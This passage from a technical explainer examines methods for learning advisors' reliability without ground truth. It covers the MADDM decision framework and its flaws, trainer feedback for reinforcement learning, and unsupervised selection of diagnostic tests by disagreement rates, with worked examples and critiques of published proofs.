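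The formula can overvalue later hires. Suppose an established advisor who is right 90% of the time has said "yes", and one who is right 70% of the time is available. The second advisor's answer can't overturn the first's, so on its own it is worth nothing to this decision. With a stake of 200, the formula still values it at 6.4 because it would change the probabilities. But the fee also buys a comparison between the two advisors, which is the only evidence about them that MADDM ever gets.

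MADDM's assumptions also don't fit the example that Guo and colleagues use to introduce it, a $1,000 loan at 9% interest. The lender makes $90 if the borrower repays and loses $1,000 if not, so it should lend only when the chance of repayment is above 1,000/1,090, or 92%. MADDM assumes the same gain for any right answer and the same loss for any wrong one, so it would approve the loan whenever that chance is above 50%. At 60%, the lender would lose an average of $346 per loan. A lender could still use MADDM's probabilities, but would have to apply the 92% cut-off separately.

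### Mixing two ways of pooling

For step 5, MADDM calculates two probabilities. One comes from the Bayesian pooling formula, with the trust estimates as reliabilities. The other is a weighted vote, in which the probability of "yes" is the total trust of those who said "yes" divided by the total trust of everyone hired. The final figure is

P = (1 − θ̄) × P(Bayes) + θ̄ × P(vote)

where θ̄ is the average uncertainty of the advisors hired. With new advisors only the vote counts, and as their records grow the Bayesian formula takes over.

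The two methods have different weaknesses. Guo's doctoral thesis, *Multi-Advisor Sequential Decision-Making Without Ground Truth* (2023), which develops MADDM further, gives the example of two coin tossers who disagree with an advisor of reliability 0.9. The coin tossers win the vote by 1.0 to 0.9, while the Bayesian formula gives them no weight. But the Bayesian formula needs accurate trust estimates. Guo tested both methods with estimates that ranged from random numbers to the true reliabilities. The vote was generally more accurate when the estimates were poor, and the Bayesian formula overtook it as they improved.

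The vote also gets the learning started, because the Bayesian formula leaves every verdict at 0.5 while all the trust estimates are 0.5. Using the vote means assuming from the first decision that agreement is a sign of being right.

In another simulation, Guo had 50 advisors of varying quality answer 1,000 questions, with about five advisors on each. When their reliabilities had a standard deviation of 0.3, the mixed rule was right 89.6% of the time and weighted voting 84.3%. When all the advisors were equally reliable, weighted voting was slightly better, at 82.9% against 81.7%, because there were no differences to learn. Guo also lists 82.6% for Bayesian pooling with the same evidence rule when the standard deviation was 0.3. Under the printed equations, that version could never have changed its starting estimates and should have been right half the time. The program must have broken the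 tie in a way the thesis doesn't describe, so this comparison is hard to interpret.

Expectation-maximization (EM), the method the hospital system used, is the obvious alternative. Guo (2023), in *Multi-Advisor Dynamic Decision Making*, objects that maximum-likelihood estimates can be far off when there are few answers, and that these errors then distort later decisions.

### Evidence in proportion to confidence

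In step 6, the evidence is the gap between the two final probabilities:

i = |P(yes) − P(no)|

A verdict with a probability of 0.9 gives i = 0.8, so MADDM adds 0.8 to α for each advisor on the winning side and 0.8 to β for each on the losing side. An even split gives no evidence. Guo calls this a cautious strategy, because doubtful verdicts hardly change anyone's record.

MADDM can overestimate how far an advisor should be trusted. If a verdict has a 90% chance of being right, the fractional counts described earlier would give an advisor on the winning side 0.9 of a right answer and 0.1 of a wrong one. MADDM gives the advisor 0.8 of a right answer and no part of a wrong one. An advisor who is always on the winning side of such verdicts should end up with a trust estimate of 0.9, but under MADDM the estimate keeps rising towards 1.

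### Two decisions in numbers

Suppose three new advisors, A, B and C, charge 12, 10 and 8 per question, and both decisions have a gain of 100 and a loss of 100. The paper does not specify whether the trial calculation of D₁ and D₂ uses an advisor's stored trust estimate or the random draw. This example uses the stored estimate.

| Decision and round | Advisor | Draw | Estimated value | Fee | Net value |
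|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, first round | A | 0.80 | 60 | 12 | **48** |
| | B | 0.35 | −30 | 10 | −40 |
| | C | 0.60 | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| 1, second round | B | 0.55 | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| | C | 0.45 | −5 | 8 | −13 |
| 2, first round | A | 0.85 | 54.4 | 12 | **42.4** |
| | B | 0.40 | −20 | 10 | −30 |
| | C | 0.70 | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| 2, second round | B | 0.55 | 3.6 | 10 | −6.4 |
| | C | 0.80 | 21.4 | 8 | **13.4** |
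| 2, third round | B | 0.40 | −5.3 | 10 | −15.3 |

On the first decision MADDM hires A, who says "yes". A's uncertainty is 1, so only the vote counts, and because A cast the only vote, the probability of "yes" is 1. Neither of the other advisors is now worth the fee, so MADDM answers "yes" and records evidence of 1 in A's favour. A's distribution becomes Beta(2, 1), with a trust estimate of 0.67 and an uncertainty of 0.67.

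On the second decision MADDM hires A again, who says "yes". The Bayesian formula gives 0.67 and the vote gives 1, so the mixture is 0.33 × 0.67 + 0.67 × 1 = 0.89. C is also worth hiring this time, so MADDM hires C, who says "no". The average uncertainty is now 0.83. The Bayesian formula still gives "yes" a probability of 0.67, the vote gives 0.67/(0.67 + 0.5) = 0.57, and the mixture is 0.59. MADDM answers "yes" and records evidence of 0.17 for A and against C. Their trust estimates are now 0.69 and 0.46.

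A prevailed over C only because of the credit from the first decision, where nobody had checked A's answer. If MADDM had happened to hire C alone on the first decision, C's answer would have prevailed on the second.

### Trust that confirms itself

The first decision follows from the printed equations. A weighted vote with one voter always gives that voter's answer a probability of 1. When the voter is new, the Bayesian part has no weight, so MADDM treats the answer as certain to be right.

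If MADDM keeps consulting only the same advisor, the mistake compounds. The second answer earns 0.78, the third 0.75, and every later one at least 0.75. After ten such decisions the advisor has a trust estimate of 0.90. These numbers would be the same for an expert, a coin tosser or someone who is always wrong, because the advisor's answers don't affect the score.

How often this happens depends on the stakes and the number of advisors. With the fees in the example, B and C both draw too low to join A on the first decision 35% of the time. With thirty new advisors, someone nearly always draws high enough, unless the stake is small. A second newcomer can at most move the verdict from 1 to 0.5, which is worth less than a quarter of the stake. If every advisor charges 15, MADDM will therefore never hire a second newcomer for a stake below 60, though it may hire a first one for any stake above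 30. It gives advisors unearned trust on early low-stakes decisions, then relies on that trust in high-stakes ones.

Likewise, new advisors who all agree get full credit, whether there are two of them or twenty. Agreement between two advisors is better evidence than one advisor's answer, but it is far from conclusive because they could agree by chance.

One fix would be to record no evidence when only one advisor has answered. A less drastic fix would be to score each advisor against a verdict that leaves out that advisor's own answer. With A's answer left out, the first decision has a probability of 0.5, so A gains no trust. On the second decision, C's answer would count against A as much as A's counts against C, because a disagreement between two advisors with no track record gives no reason to trust one more than the other.

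### Going back over past decisions

MADDM's last step is retrospective recalibration, which Guo and colleagues describe as similar to EM. After each new decision, MADDM pools each past set of answers again using the current trust estimates, then updates those estimates from the resulting verdict. It repeats this until the estimates barely change.

Reviewing old decisions can correct an unearned score, but only with evidence from other decisions. Suppose an advisor got full credit for a lone answer and has since been on the losing side so often that the record is Beta(2, 6). Pooling the old answer again gives it a probability of 0.44, so MADDM reverses the old verdict and counts the advisor as wrong. Without such disagreements, a review leaves the advisor's credit almost unchanged.

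A more basic problem is that the paper's update rule adds evidence to α and β each time it scores a decision, but no printed step removes what that decision contributed before. Taken literally, the rule would make a review count each old answer again on every pass. In the example, five passes over the two decisions would raise A's trust estimate from 0.69 to 0.90 and lower C's from 0.46 to 0.19. The probability of "yes" on the second decision would rise from 0.59 to 0.91, although A has given only two answers and C only one. Since MADDM holds a review after every decision, it would count the first answer about a thousand times in a run of a thousand decisions.

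Guo's thesis states that the previous update for a decision must be removed before the new one is added, though its pseudocode still omits this step. With this correction, the trust estimates in the example settle at 0.67 for A and 0.44 for C, and the probability of "yes" on the second decision settles at 0.63. The thesis reports the same utilities as the paper, so the two presumably describe one program, which may have removed old evidence all along. Anyone who implements MADDM from the paper alone would double-count evidence.

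The stopping rule is also faulty in both documents. MADDM adds up the signed changes in all the trust estimates and stops when the total is at or below a small positive threshold. A rise for one advisor therefore cancels a fall for another, and any negative total stops the review, even if every estimate has fallen sharply. When the first corrected review re-scores the second decision, A's estimate rises by 0.005 and C's falls by 0.010. The total is −0.004, so the review stops after one pass. The pseudocode also resets the comparison before each old decision, so the total covers only the last decision in the list.

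Stopping early does less harm than the double counting, because MADDM starts another review after the next decision and can continue the correction. In the example, the early stop leaves A at 0.665 instead of 0.670. Summing the absolute changes over a whole pass would fix the problem.

### Does it earn more than simpler rules?

Guo and colleagues tested MADDM on 30 simulated advisors and 1,000 decisions. They varied the advisors' average reliability from 0.51 to 1 in 50 steps, with a standard deviation of 0.3 and 100 runs at each step. An advisor's fee averaged 20 times its reliability, so better advisors tended to cost more. Gains and losses each had a mean and standard deviation of 100 in the first setting and 500 in the second.

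The rivals were:

- *fixed number*, which asks five advisors about every decision;
- *fixed budget*, which spends up to 10% of the stake;
- *random voting*, which asks three advisors at random and follows the majority.

The first two pool answers by EM and choose advisors by epsilon-greedy choice, ranking them by the fee for each unit of reliability above 0.5. Guo and colleagues tuned the number of advisors, the budget and ε to give each rival its best result. They measured *utility*, meaning gains minus losses and fees. They give no unit, so the figures are useful only for comparison. Each is a mean with its standard deviation:

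| Method | Lower stakes | Higher stakes | Lower stakes, everyone asked first | Higher stakes, everyone asked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDM | 5.19 ± 7.68 | 42.69 ± 27.38 | 7.09 ± 4.43 | 44.97 ± 22.84 |
| Fixed number | 3.76 ± 5.95 | 30.89 ± 33.03 | 5.15 ± 4.32 | 38.89 ± 24.11 |
| Fixed budget | 2.85 ± 7.51 | 35.46 ± 28.11 | 6.26 ± 4.79 | 37.58 ± 22.68 |
| Random voting | 3.27 ± 2.84 | 34.16 ± 16.31 | 3.24 ± 2.93 | 34.14 ± 16.20 |

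In the last two columns, MADDM and the first two rivals consult all 30 advisors on each of the first ten decisions and then follow their usual rules.

MADDM has the highest average in every column, 38% above the best rival in the first and 20% above in the second. The standard deviations are large, and at lower stakes MADDM's is bigger than its mean. Part of this spread comes from combining panels of near-perfect advisors with panels of advisors who were close to guessing. All the methods were tested on the same panels and decisions, so the averages are more comparable than the spread suggests. Guo and colleagues compared MADDM with each rival at each accuracy level, and 527 of the 600 differences were statistically significant, counting differences in either direction. MADDM lost to random voting when the advisors were poor.

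The experiment tests MADDM only as a whole. It includes no version without the review, without the mixed pooling rule or with equal fees, so the results don't show which part accounts for the earnings. The other methods also differ from MADDM in how they choose advisors, pool answers and decide when to stop.

### Why random voting sometimes won

When the average reliability is 0.51, nearly half the advisors are worse than a coin toss. A method that learns from agreement can then settle on the mirror solution from the last section, where it rates the bad advisors as reliable and the good ones as unreliable, and keeps losing money for as long as it runs.

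To see the size of the risk, suppose half the advisors are right 85% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, and each decision gains 100 if right and loses 100 if wrong. A method that permanently sides with its first advisor's group makes 70 per decision in half of all runs and loses 60 in the other half, for an average of 5 before fees. Three random advisors have a correct majority 53.7% of the time, which makes about 7.5 per decision before fees in every run. Because random voting can't learn whom to trust, it can't settle on the wrong group, which also helps explain why its standard deviations are so much smaller.

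*MTIRL* (Guo, Norman and Gerding, 2022), which presents the earlier version of the method, explicitly assumes that more than half of the advisors are better than chance. The tests at 0.51 are at the edge of this condition, and a particular panel of 30 will often fail it.

MADDM resisted bad advisors better than the two rival learning methods did. It starts with a wide distribution for every advisor, so it samples high values for many of them and hires more. As its trust estimates sharpen, it hires fewer. It also hires more when the stakes are higher, because each answer is then worth more.

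### Asking everyone first

Early verdicts matter most because all later trust depends on them. If thirty independent advisors are each right 60% of the time and a coin toss settles ties, their majority verdict is correct on 86% of questions, compared with 65% for three such advisors. Asking everyone also gives each advisor a record from the first decision and removes the problem of the lone newcomer.

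The gains in the table fit this explanation. At lower stakes, where MADDM would otherwise start with few advisors, asking everyone first raised its utility by 37%. At higher stakes, where it already hires many advisors at the start, the gain was 5%. The fixed-budget method gained the most. Starting with ten well-supported verdicts raised its utility from 2.85 to 6.26 and put it ahead of ordinary MADDM at lower stakes.

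The cost is easy to estimate. At an average reliability of 0.75 the average fee is about 15, so consulting 30 advisors on ten decisions costs about 4,500. Spread over the other 990 decisions, this is about 4.5 each. With an average stake of 200, the better trust estimates have to raise accuracy by 2.3 percentage points to pay for it, and with an average stake of 1,000 by about half a point. (The true cost is somewhat lower, because MADDM would have hired some of these advisors anyway.)

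With only 50 decisions in total, the early consultation would cost more than 110 for each of the remaining 40. At an average stake of 200, even going from coin tossing to perfect accuracy gains only 100 per decision, so the consultation could never recover its cost. It also wastes money when the advisors are all good. If every advisor is always right, the best policy is to hire the cheapest one each time, and the fees of about 6,000 for the first ten decisions buy no useful information. Guo and colleagues found that the ordinary version did better at high average reliability for this reason.

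They chose ten after trying every number from 1 to 15 in the same simulations, so it suits a run of 1,000 decisions with 30 advisors and may not suit other runs. They say MADDM has no settings to tune, but this is true only of the ordinary version. Someone who knows nothing about the advisors could reasonably use the early consultation to reduce the risk of trusting the wrong group, and do less of it when the run is short.

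Asking every advisor doesn't help when most of them are wrong, because it makes the wrong verdict more certain. For that case, Guo and colleagues suggest including some decisions with known answers, starting with a few advisors known to be good, or using prior information about the advisors. Checking a single answer may be cheaper than asking everyone, since one round with all 30 advisors costs 450 at the fees above.

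### Human trainers for a learning agent

The 2022 paper applied the same trust model and pooling rule to *reinforcement learning*, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Rewards are often rare, and may come only at the end of a game, for example, so human trainers can speed up learning by judging individual moves. However, the agent also learns any mistakes the trainers make.

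Guo and colleagues have several trainers judge whether a move was the best available, then pool their answers into a good or bad reward for the agent. The agent often repeats a move in the same position, so the system stores the answers and reuses them. When a move is repeated, the system asks for more answers with probability 1 − i, where i is its current confidence in the stored verdict, and adds any it receives to the old ones. If five new trainers split four to one, the first verdict has a 0.8 probability of being right. That verdict changes the estimates of how much each trainer can be trusted, and pooling the same answers again with the new estimates raises the probability to about 0.88. This makes i about 0.75, so the system asks again about 25% of the time when the agent repeats the move. After a three-to-two split, it asks again about 70% of the time.

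MADDM reviews old answers to improve its trust estimates, without paying new fees. The training system can also buy new answers to an old question, which is worth the fees because the agent will use the corrected verdict again.

The agent was tested on a grid of 100 squares, where it had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. The five trainers were simulated by taking correct judgments from a fully trained program and making each trainer give a wrong one at some fixed rate. With average reliabilities between 0.55 and 0.9, the system with reviews produced better policies than a version that never revised its first verdict. At an average of 0.7, the agent with reviews learned about 90% of the best moves, compared with about 70% for an agent with one trainer. When the average was below 0.8, the version without reviews needed almost twice as many training steps, because a wrong verdict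 could send the agent in circles. Of 100 comparisons with the two other versions, 38 were statistically significant.

The third version asked the trainers after every move and kept no record. It used about ten times as many answers and still did worse than the system with reviews, because repeated asking is useful only when answers to the same question are collected. Here, each new verdict was as likely to be wrong as the one before and could replace a correct one.

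The simulation probably makes this idea look better than it is, because a simulated trainer's mistakes are independent even when it is asked twice about the same move. Repeat answers from the same five people would add much less than the formula assumes, as with the anaesthetist who graded the same forms three times.

Guo also tested whether trainers should give more detail than a yes or no. Without mistakes, yes/no judgments and rankings of the possible moves worked about equally well. When 5% of the judgments were wrong, an agent on the 100-square cliff grid needed about 7,000 steps with yes/no judgments and 11,800 with rankings. With numerical scores, it never learned the best policy. Asking only for a yes or no therefore loses little information here and limits the damage from wrong answers. These trainers were also simulated, so the test doesn't measure how much harder people find it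 to rank moves than to approve or reject them.

### More answers, and advice with known outcomes

The last part of Guo's thesis extends the trust model and pooling rule to questions with more than two answers, but without fees. With five advisors per question, the mixed rule's lead over weighted voting falls from about five percentage points with two possible answers to less than one with ten, where Bayesian pooling alone is marginally ahead. When there are nine wrong answers, advisors who are wrong seldom agree with each other, so even a small amount of agreement is good evidence and the choice of pooling rule matters less. The simulation chose wrong answers at random, but real advisors often make the same mistake, which would make agreement weaker evidence and the choice of rule more important again.

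*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) also compares fees with value. It studies a system that chooses an expert for each case and can buy extra information for that expert, for example in fraud screening. A weaker expert can become the best choice if the extra information reduces the expected loss by enough to cover the information's fee and close the gap to the other experts. The system learns these reductions from past cases with correct labels, whereas MADDM has to infer the value of advice from agreement.

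*Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has an agent in simple navigation tasks decide when a language model's suggestion is worth the price of a query. Its experiments vary the price to check whether the agent asks less when advice costs more. They also count wrong advice accepted separately from correct advice rejected, since a single accuracy figure would not distinguish the two errors. MADDM's simulations could report both counts because the simulator has the right answers. A lender using MADDM could not, because it eventually sees repayment or default only for the loans it makes.

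## Choosing among diagnostic tests from disagreement alone

MADDM can hire its advisors in any order and pools their answers. A clinic usually follows a fixed order. It starts with a cheap test such as a questionnaire, may go on to a blood test or a scan, and acts on the last result it has. The clinic has to decide where in the sequence to stop. It knows what each test costs but not how often each one is wrong, and it may never learn whether a particular patient was ill.

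Hanawal, Szepesvari and Saligrama (2016), in *Sequential Learning without Feedback*, formulated this as a learning problem and gave airport security as another example. Verma, Hanawal and Hemachandra (2020), in *Thompson Sampling for Unsupervised Sequential Selection*, named it *unsupervised sequential selection* (USS) and applied Thompson sampling to it. The tests are the advisors, and each gives a yes/no answer. Test i is wrong with probability γᵢ, and running tests 1 to i costs Cᵢ in total. Costs are measured in wrong diagnoses, so a test that costs 0.15 is worth running on 100 patients only if it prevents more than 15 wrong diagnoses. Stopping at test i has an expected loss of γᵢ + Cᵢ, and the best stopping point is the test with the smallest sum.

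If the clinic later learned each patient's true state, it could use ordinary Thompson sampling. Otherwise, it can observe only how often two tests disagree.

### How disagreement limits improvement

Take an earlier test i and a later test j. When they agree, both are right or both are wrong, so these patients add the same amount to each error rate. When they disagree, exactly one is right. Let a be the share of patients for whom only the later test is right, and b the share for whom only the earlier test is right. The disagreement rate dᵢⱼ is a + b, and the improvement in accuracy, γᵢ − γⱼ, is a − b. Therefore

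γᵢ − γⱼ = dᵢⱼ − 2b

Since b can't be negative, the later test can't improve accuracy by more than the disagreement rate. If two tests disagree on 10% of patients, switching to the later one prevents at most 10 wrong diagnoses per 100 patients. This holds even if the tests tend to make the same mistakes.

Hanawal and colleagues measured these quantities on two public medical datasets with known diagnoses. In each, they trained one classifier on cheap information, such as the patient's history, and another on everything available:

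| Dataset | Error rate, cheap | Error rate, costly | Only the cheap one right (b) | Improvement | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| diabetes | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.065 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| heart disease | 0.305 | 0.169 | 0.051 | 0.136 | 0.238 |

The disagreement rate is 2.4 times the improvement in the diabetes data and 1.75 times the improvement in the heart data because of b, which they regard as small.

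The table also shows why the clinic can't infer the tests' reliability the way a hospital might infer many doctors' reliability from their labels. That method requires independent errors. In the diabetes data, both classifiers are wrong about the same 16.5% of patients, but if their errors were independent, the figure would be 7.4%. Errors in a sequence like this will often overlap, because the costly classifier uses all the information the cheap one has.

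### Strong and weak dominance

*Strong dominance* means that whenever a test is right about a patient, every later test is right too. If Y is the patient's true state and Yⁱ is the answer of test i, then

Yⁱ = Y implies Yʲ = Y for every j > i

This makes b zero for every pair, so the disagreement rate equals the improvement and the clinic can find the best test by counting disagreements. Neither dataset in the table quite meets this condition.

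*Weak dominance* allows later tests to spoil some right answers. If test m is the best stopping point, the condition is

Cⱼ − Cₘ > dₘⱼ for every j > m

The condition requires that going on from the best test to any later one cost more than the share of patients whose answer would change. It therefore depends on prices as well as on the tests. It holds when the best test is the last one, because no test follows it, and whenever strong dominance holds. The *margin*, ξ, is the smallest difference between the added cost and the share of patients whose answer would change, taken over all later tests.

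Under weak dominance, a clinic that knows the disagreement rates can find the best test with a simple rule. It stops at the first test for which the extra cost of every later test exceeds the disagreement rate between the two, or at the last test if no earlier one qualifies. The rule never stops before the best test, because the extra cost of moving to the best test from any earlier one is at most the improvement, which is at most the disagreement rate. Weak dominance ensures that the rule doesn't go past the best test.

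### Two clinics with the same data

Suppose two clinics each have a cheap test and a costly one. The costly test adds 0.15 to the cost, and the two tests disagree on 25% of patients.

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests right | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Both tests wrong | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Only the costly test right | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Only the cheap test right | 0 | 0.10 |
| Improvement from the costly test | 0.25 | 0.05 |
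| Improvement minus extra cost | +0.10 | −0.10 |

Clinic A should run the costly test and Clinic B should not. But the test results can follow the same pattern at both clinics, because the clinics differ in their patients' true states, which neither clinic sees. Any learning method will therefore behave the same way at both. If it runs the costly test on a share f of patients, it loses 0.10 × (1 − f) per patient at Clinic A and 0.10 × f at Clinic B. At least one clinic therefore loses 0.05 or more per patient, however much data it collects.

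Clinic A satisfies weak dominance because its last test is its best, but Clinic B doesn't. No method can learn the right choice both for Clinic B and for every problem that satisfies weak dominance. Hanawal and colleagues prove more generally that learning is possible only if the tests' answers alone determine the best stopping point. They also prove that weak dominance is essentially a maximal condition of this kind, meaning that relaxing it makes some problem unlearnable.

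Assuming weak dominance amounts to treating every clinic with these data as Clinic A. A clinic with reasons to distrust the costly test could still assume the opposite.

A clinic could also establish the truth for a few disputed patients. If the costly test is right in a share q of disagreements, its improvement is (2q − 1) × 0.25, which exceeds the extra cost of 0.15 only when q is above 0.8. At Clinic B, q is 0.6. If the clinic checked 30 disputed patients, the costly test would have only a 2% chance of being right about 24 or more.

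### Thompson sampling for disagreement rates

Verma and colleagues' algorithm, USS-TS, keeps a Beta distribution for each pair of tests. It describes how often the two disagree, so α counts disagreements and β counts agreements. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start every pair at Beta(1, 1).
2. Run test 1 on the new patient.
3. For each later test, draw a disagreement rate with the current test from that pair's Beta distribution.
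4. Stop if the extra cost of each later test is greater than its draw, or if no tests are left. Otherwise run the next test and return to step 3.
5. Use the answer of the last test run as the diagnosis.
6. For every pair of tests run on this patient, add 1 to α if their answers differed and 1 to β if they matched.

The counts contain no information about which test was right, so USS-TS has no trust estimates. A high draw in USS-TS favours going on to the next test, whereas in ordinary Thompson sampling it favours the advisor it was drawn for.

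Pairs with short records often produce high draws, so early patients get more tests. The clinic needs this exploration because it can compare two tests only on patients who have had both. Exploration costs what the clinic spends on tests that turn out to be unnecessary, less the cost of any errors they prevent.

USS-TS learns one stopping point for all patients, so a patient's own results don't affect when it stops. But a doctor might order a scan only after a positive blood test.

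### Two examples with an extra cost of 0.15

Suppose a clinic has two tests, and the costly one again adds 0.15. USS-TS stops after the cheap test whenever its draw is below 0.15. The table gives the chance of this if the observed disagreements match the true rate:

| Patients given both tests so far | Chance of stopping early, 10% disagreement | Chance of stopping early, 25% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
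| 0 | 15% | 15% |
| 20 | 63% | 8% |
| 100 | 91% | 0.3% |

When the tests disagree 10% of the time, stopping early is right whichever test is more accurate, because the extra cost exceeds the disagreement rate. USS-TS gradually stops running the costly test.

With 25% disagreement, USS-TS settles on the costly test, which is the right choice at Clinic A. At Clinic B, where the true improvement is only 0.05, this choice loses 0.10 per patient for as long as the clinic uses USS-TS. Over 10,000 patients, the extra tests cost as much as 1,500 wrong diagnoses and prevent 500. More data only narrows the estimate of the disagreement rate around the correct value of 0.25, but in 40% of the disagreements there, the costly test replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

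Raising the price of the costly test can make Clinic B better off. At an extra cost of 0.24, USS-TS still ends up choosing the costly test and loses 0.19 per patient. At 0.26 it stops choosing that test, and its average loss per patient shrinks towards zero. Verma and colleagues found the same sudden change in their simulations when they raised costs past the point where weak dominance begins to hold.

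With two tests, the long-run loss cannot exceed 2b per patient, because USS-TS settles on the costly test only if its extra cost is no greater than the disagreement rate. The limit is 0.20 at Clinic B. With the error patterns in the earlier table, it is 0.13 for the diabetes data and 0.10 for the heart data. If later tests are at least as accurate as earlier ones, the clinic pays too much but doesn't make more mistakes.

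### What the regret bounds assume

When weak dominance holds, Verma and colleagues prove that the regret of USS-TS grows logarithmically. For each test j beyond the best test m, the main term is

Δⱼ × ln T / K(dₘⱼ, Cⱼ − Cₘ)

where T is the number of patients, Δⱼ is the loss from stopping at test j rather than test m, and K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the Lai–Robbins limit. In the example with 10% disagreement, K(0.10, 0.15) is 0.0109, which allows about 845 unnecessary tests among the first 10,000 patients and 1,270 among the first million. Each loses between 0.05 and 0.15, depending on how many of the disagreements are improvements (assuming that the costly test is no less accurate).

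The proof also assumes that the draws rank the tests consistently. If they rank test 1 above test 2 and test 2 above test 3, they must also rank test 1 above test 3. This always holds with two tests, but it can fail with three. Suppose the total costs are 0, 0.10 and 0.20, and the draws are 0.05 for tests 1 and 2, 0.05 for tests 2 and 3, and 0.25 for tests 1 and 3. These draws rank test 1 above test 2 and test 2 above test 3, but test 3 above test 1. True disagreement rates can't take these values, because tests 1 and 3 can differ only when one of them differs from test 2. USS-TS can still produce them because it makes each draw separately.

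Verma and colleagues also give bounds that don't depend on the margin. For N tests, regret is of order √(NT ln T) under strong dominance and (N ln T)^(1/3) × T^(2/3) under weak dominance. The proof of the second bound has a gap. It counts each use of a test with a very small margin as a loss equal to the margin, although the true loss can be far larger. Suppose two tests are equally accurate, disagree about 24.9% of patients, and differ in cost by 0.25. Each use of the costlier test loses 0.25, but the margin is only 0.001. The posterior's standard deviation falls to 0.001 only after about 187,000 patients have had both tests. Until then, USS-TS runs the costlier test on roughly half of patients.

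The proof works if the margin is above roughly (ln T / T)^(1/3), which is about 0.1 for T = 10,000 patients. That rules out even the example with 10% disagreement, whose margin is 0.05, though the logarithmic bound still applies to it.

A margin of exactly zero causes a related problem. Hanawal and colleagues' original definition of weak dominance allowed the extra cost to equal the disagreement rate. *Online Algorithm for Unsupervised Sensor Selection* (Verma, Hanawal and colleagues, 2019) excludes this case because no finite amount of data can settle whether the rate exactly equals the cost or slightly exceeds it. The paper also shows that the same condition is enough for tests in any order of accuracy, so the clinic needn't know in advance whether later tests are more accurate.

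### Results against the upper-confidence rule

The 2019 paper introduced USS-UCB, the main alternative to USS-TS. It compares the extra cost with the observed disagreement rate plus a bonus of √(α ln t / n), where t is the number of patients so far, n is the number who have had both tests, and α is a setting, not a Beta count. Adding the bonus favours the costly test. Subtracting it could trap the clinic at a test that is too cheap, because once the clinic stopped early, n would stay fixed while ln t grew. The lower bound would then keep falling, and the clinic would never run the later test again. An added bonus grows until the clinic tries the later test again.

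The bonus requires more patients to have both tests, though. In the example with 10% disagreement, with α = 0.5 and 10,000 patients, it falls below the margin of 0.05 only after about 1,840 patients have had both tests, compared with 845 for USS-TS.

Verma and colleagues compared the methods on the diabetes and heart datasets, using three classifiers as the tests. Each classifier used more of the patient's information than the one before. For diabetes, the first used the patient's profile, the second added a glucose test and the third added an insulin test. Averaged over 500 runs of 10,000 rounds each, USS-TS had much lower regret than both USS-UCB with α = 0.5 and a heuristic from the 2016 paper with α = 1.5. The researchers published these results as curves, without final totals. Such comparisons depend heavily on the size of the bonus, which α controls. In the 2019 experiments, USS-UCB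 did no better than the heuristic when both used α = 1.5.

The samples are also small. The diabetes dataset has 768 patients and the heart dataset has 297, so 10,000 rounds go through the diabetes patients about 13 times and the heart patients about 34 times.

Weak dominance held in four of the five cost settings for each real dataset, and in four of five for a synthetic one. This isn't an estimate of how often it holds in practice, because the researchers chose the costs and included one failure in each set on purpose. In the failing settings, regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds. The published error rates and costs show which test USS-TS must settle on and what it loses:

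| Dataset | Error rates of the three tests | Total costs | Best test | USS-TS settles on | Loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| synthetic | 0.394, 0.290, 0.136 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.41 | 2 | 3 | 0.056 |
| diabetes | 0.310, 0.233, 0.228 | 0.05, 0.146, 0.30 | 1 | 2 | 0.019 |
| heart disease | 0.293, 0.203, 0.148 | 0.20, 0.25, 0.325 | 2 | 3 | 0.021 |

Real prices show more clearly when the condition fails. In the 2016 paper, the patient history for diabetes costs $6 and the full set of tests costs $46. With the improvement of 0.09 and disagreement of 0.22 in the earlier table, the extra $40 is worth paying only if avoiding a wrong diagnosis is worth more than $444, but a clinic using the disagreement rule would pay it from $182 upwards. A clinic that puts the value at $300 would keep paying $40 for a benefit worth $27. For heart disease, where the extra cost is $574, the rule fails when avoiding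 a wrong diagnosis is worth between about $2,400 and $4,200.

Both earlier papers also tested a version of their algorithm that was given the true diagnoses. That version had lower regret, but Hanawal and colleagues found that the regret without diagnoses was within a constant factor of it in typical cases. Where weak dominance holds, the algorithm can still learn without the diagnoses, but more slowly.

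### Later extensions

A single stopping point for all patients is wasteful if some are at much higher risk than others. Verma, Szepesvári and colleagues (2020), in *Online Algorithm for Unsupervised Sequential Selection with Contextual Information*, use a logistic model to predict from a patient's features how likely two tests are to disagree. Regret is again logarithmic in the number of patients, but weak dominance must now hold for every patient. The diabetes data didn't meet this condition, so they reported total cost instead of regret. Their method had a lower total cost than always stopping at the second test, always stopping at the third, or choosing at random. They didn't compare it with always stopping at the first.

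*Unsupervised Early Exit in DNNs with Multiple Exits* (2022) applies the same framework inside a neural network. Some versions of the language model BERT can answer at exits partway through their layers, and later exits use more computing time. The system has to choose an exit without knowing which answers are correct.

Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing*, address the problem at Clinic B more directly. Their system decides when to pass a question from a small language model to a stronger, more expensive one. It scores each question by

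P(the strong model's answer differs from the weak one's) − P(two answers from the strong model differ)

The second term corrects for the strong model's uncertainty. Suppose the strong model answers a question with X 70% of the time and Z 30% of the time. Two of its answers differ with probability 1 − 0.7² − 0.3² = 0.42. If the weak model answers Z, the score is 0.70 − 0.42 = 0.28, and if it answers X, the score is 0.30 − 0.42 = −0.12. The score equals the expected gain in accuracy from using the strong model's answer instead of the weak model's if X is correct with probability 0.7 and Z with probability 0.3, matching how often the strong model gives each answer. The system learns to predict both terms from past answers, without being told which are correct, and sends the questions with the highest scores to the strong model. Unlike USS-TS, it decides case by case and takes the weak model's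 answer into account.

On benchmarks in mathematics, database queries and programming, the corrected score led to more accurate answers than disagreement alone. At the budgets tested, it also did better than a predictor trained on correct answers, which predicts when the weak model is likely to be wrong but not whether the strong model would do better. The correction also helped significantly in a simulated online shop, but it made no significant difference in a set of tool-use tasks that were difficult even for the strong model.

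The correction depends on the strong model giving different answers when it is likely to be wrong. If Clinic B's costly test were a trained classifier that always gives the same answer for the same patient, the average score would still be 0.25, and the clinic would still overestimate the improvement fivefold.

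## Deciding when a teacher is worth asking

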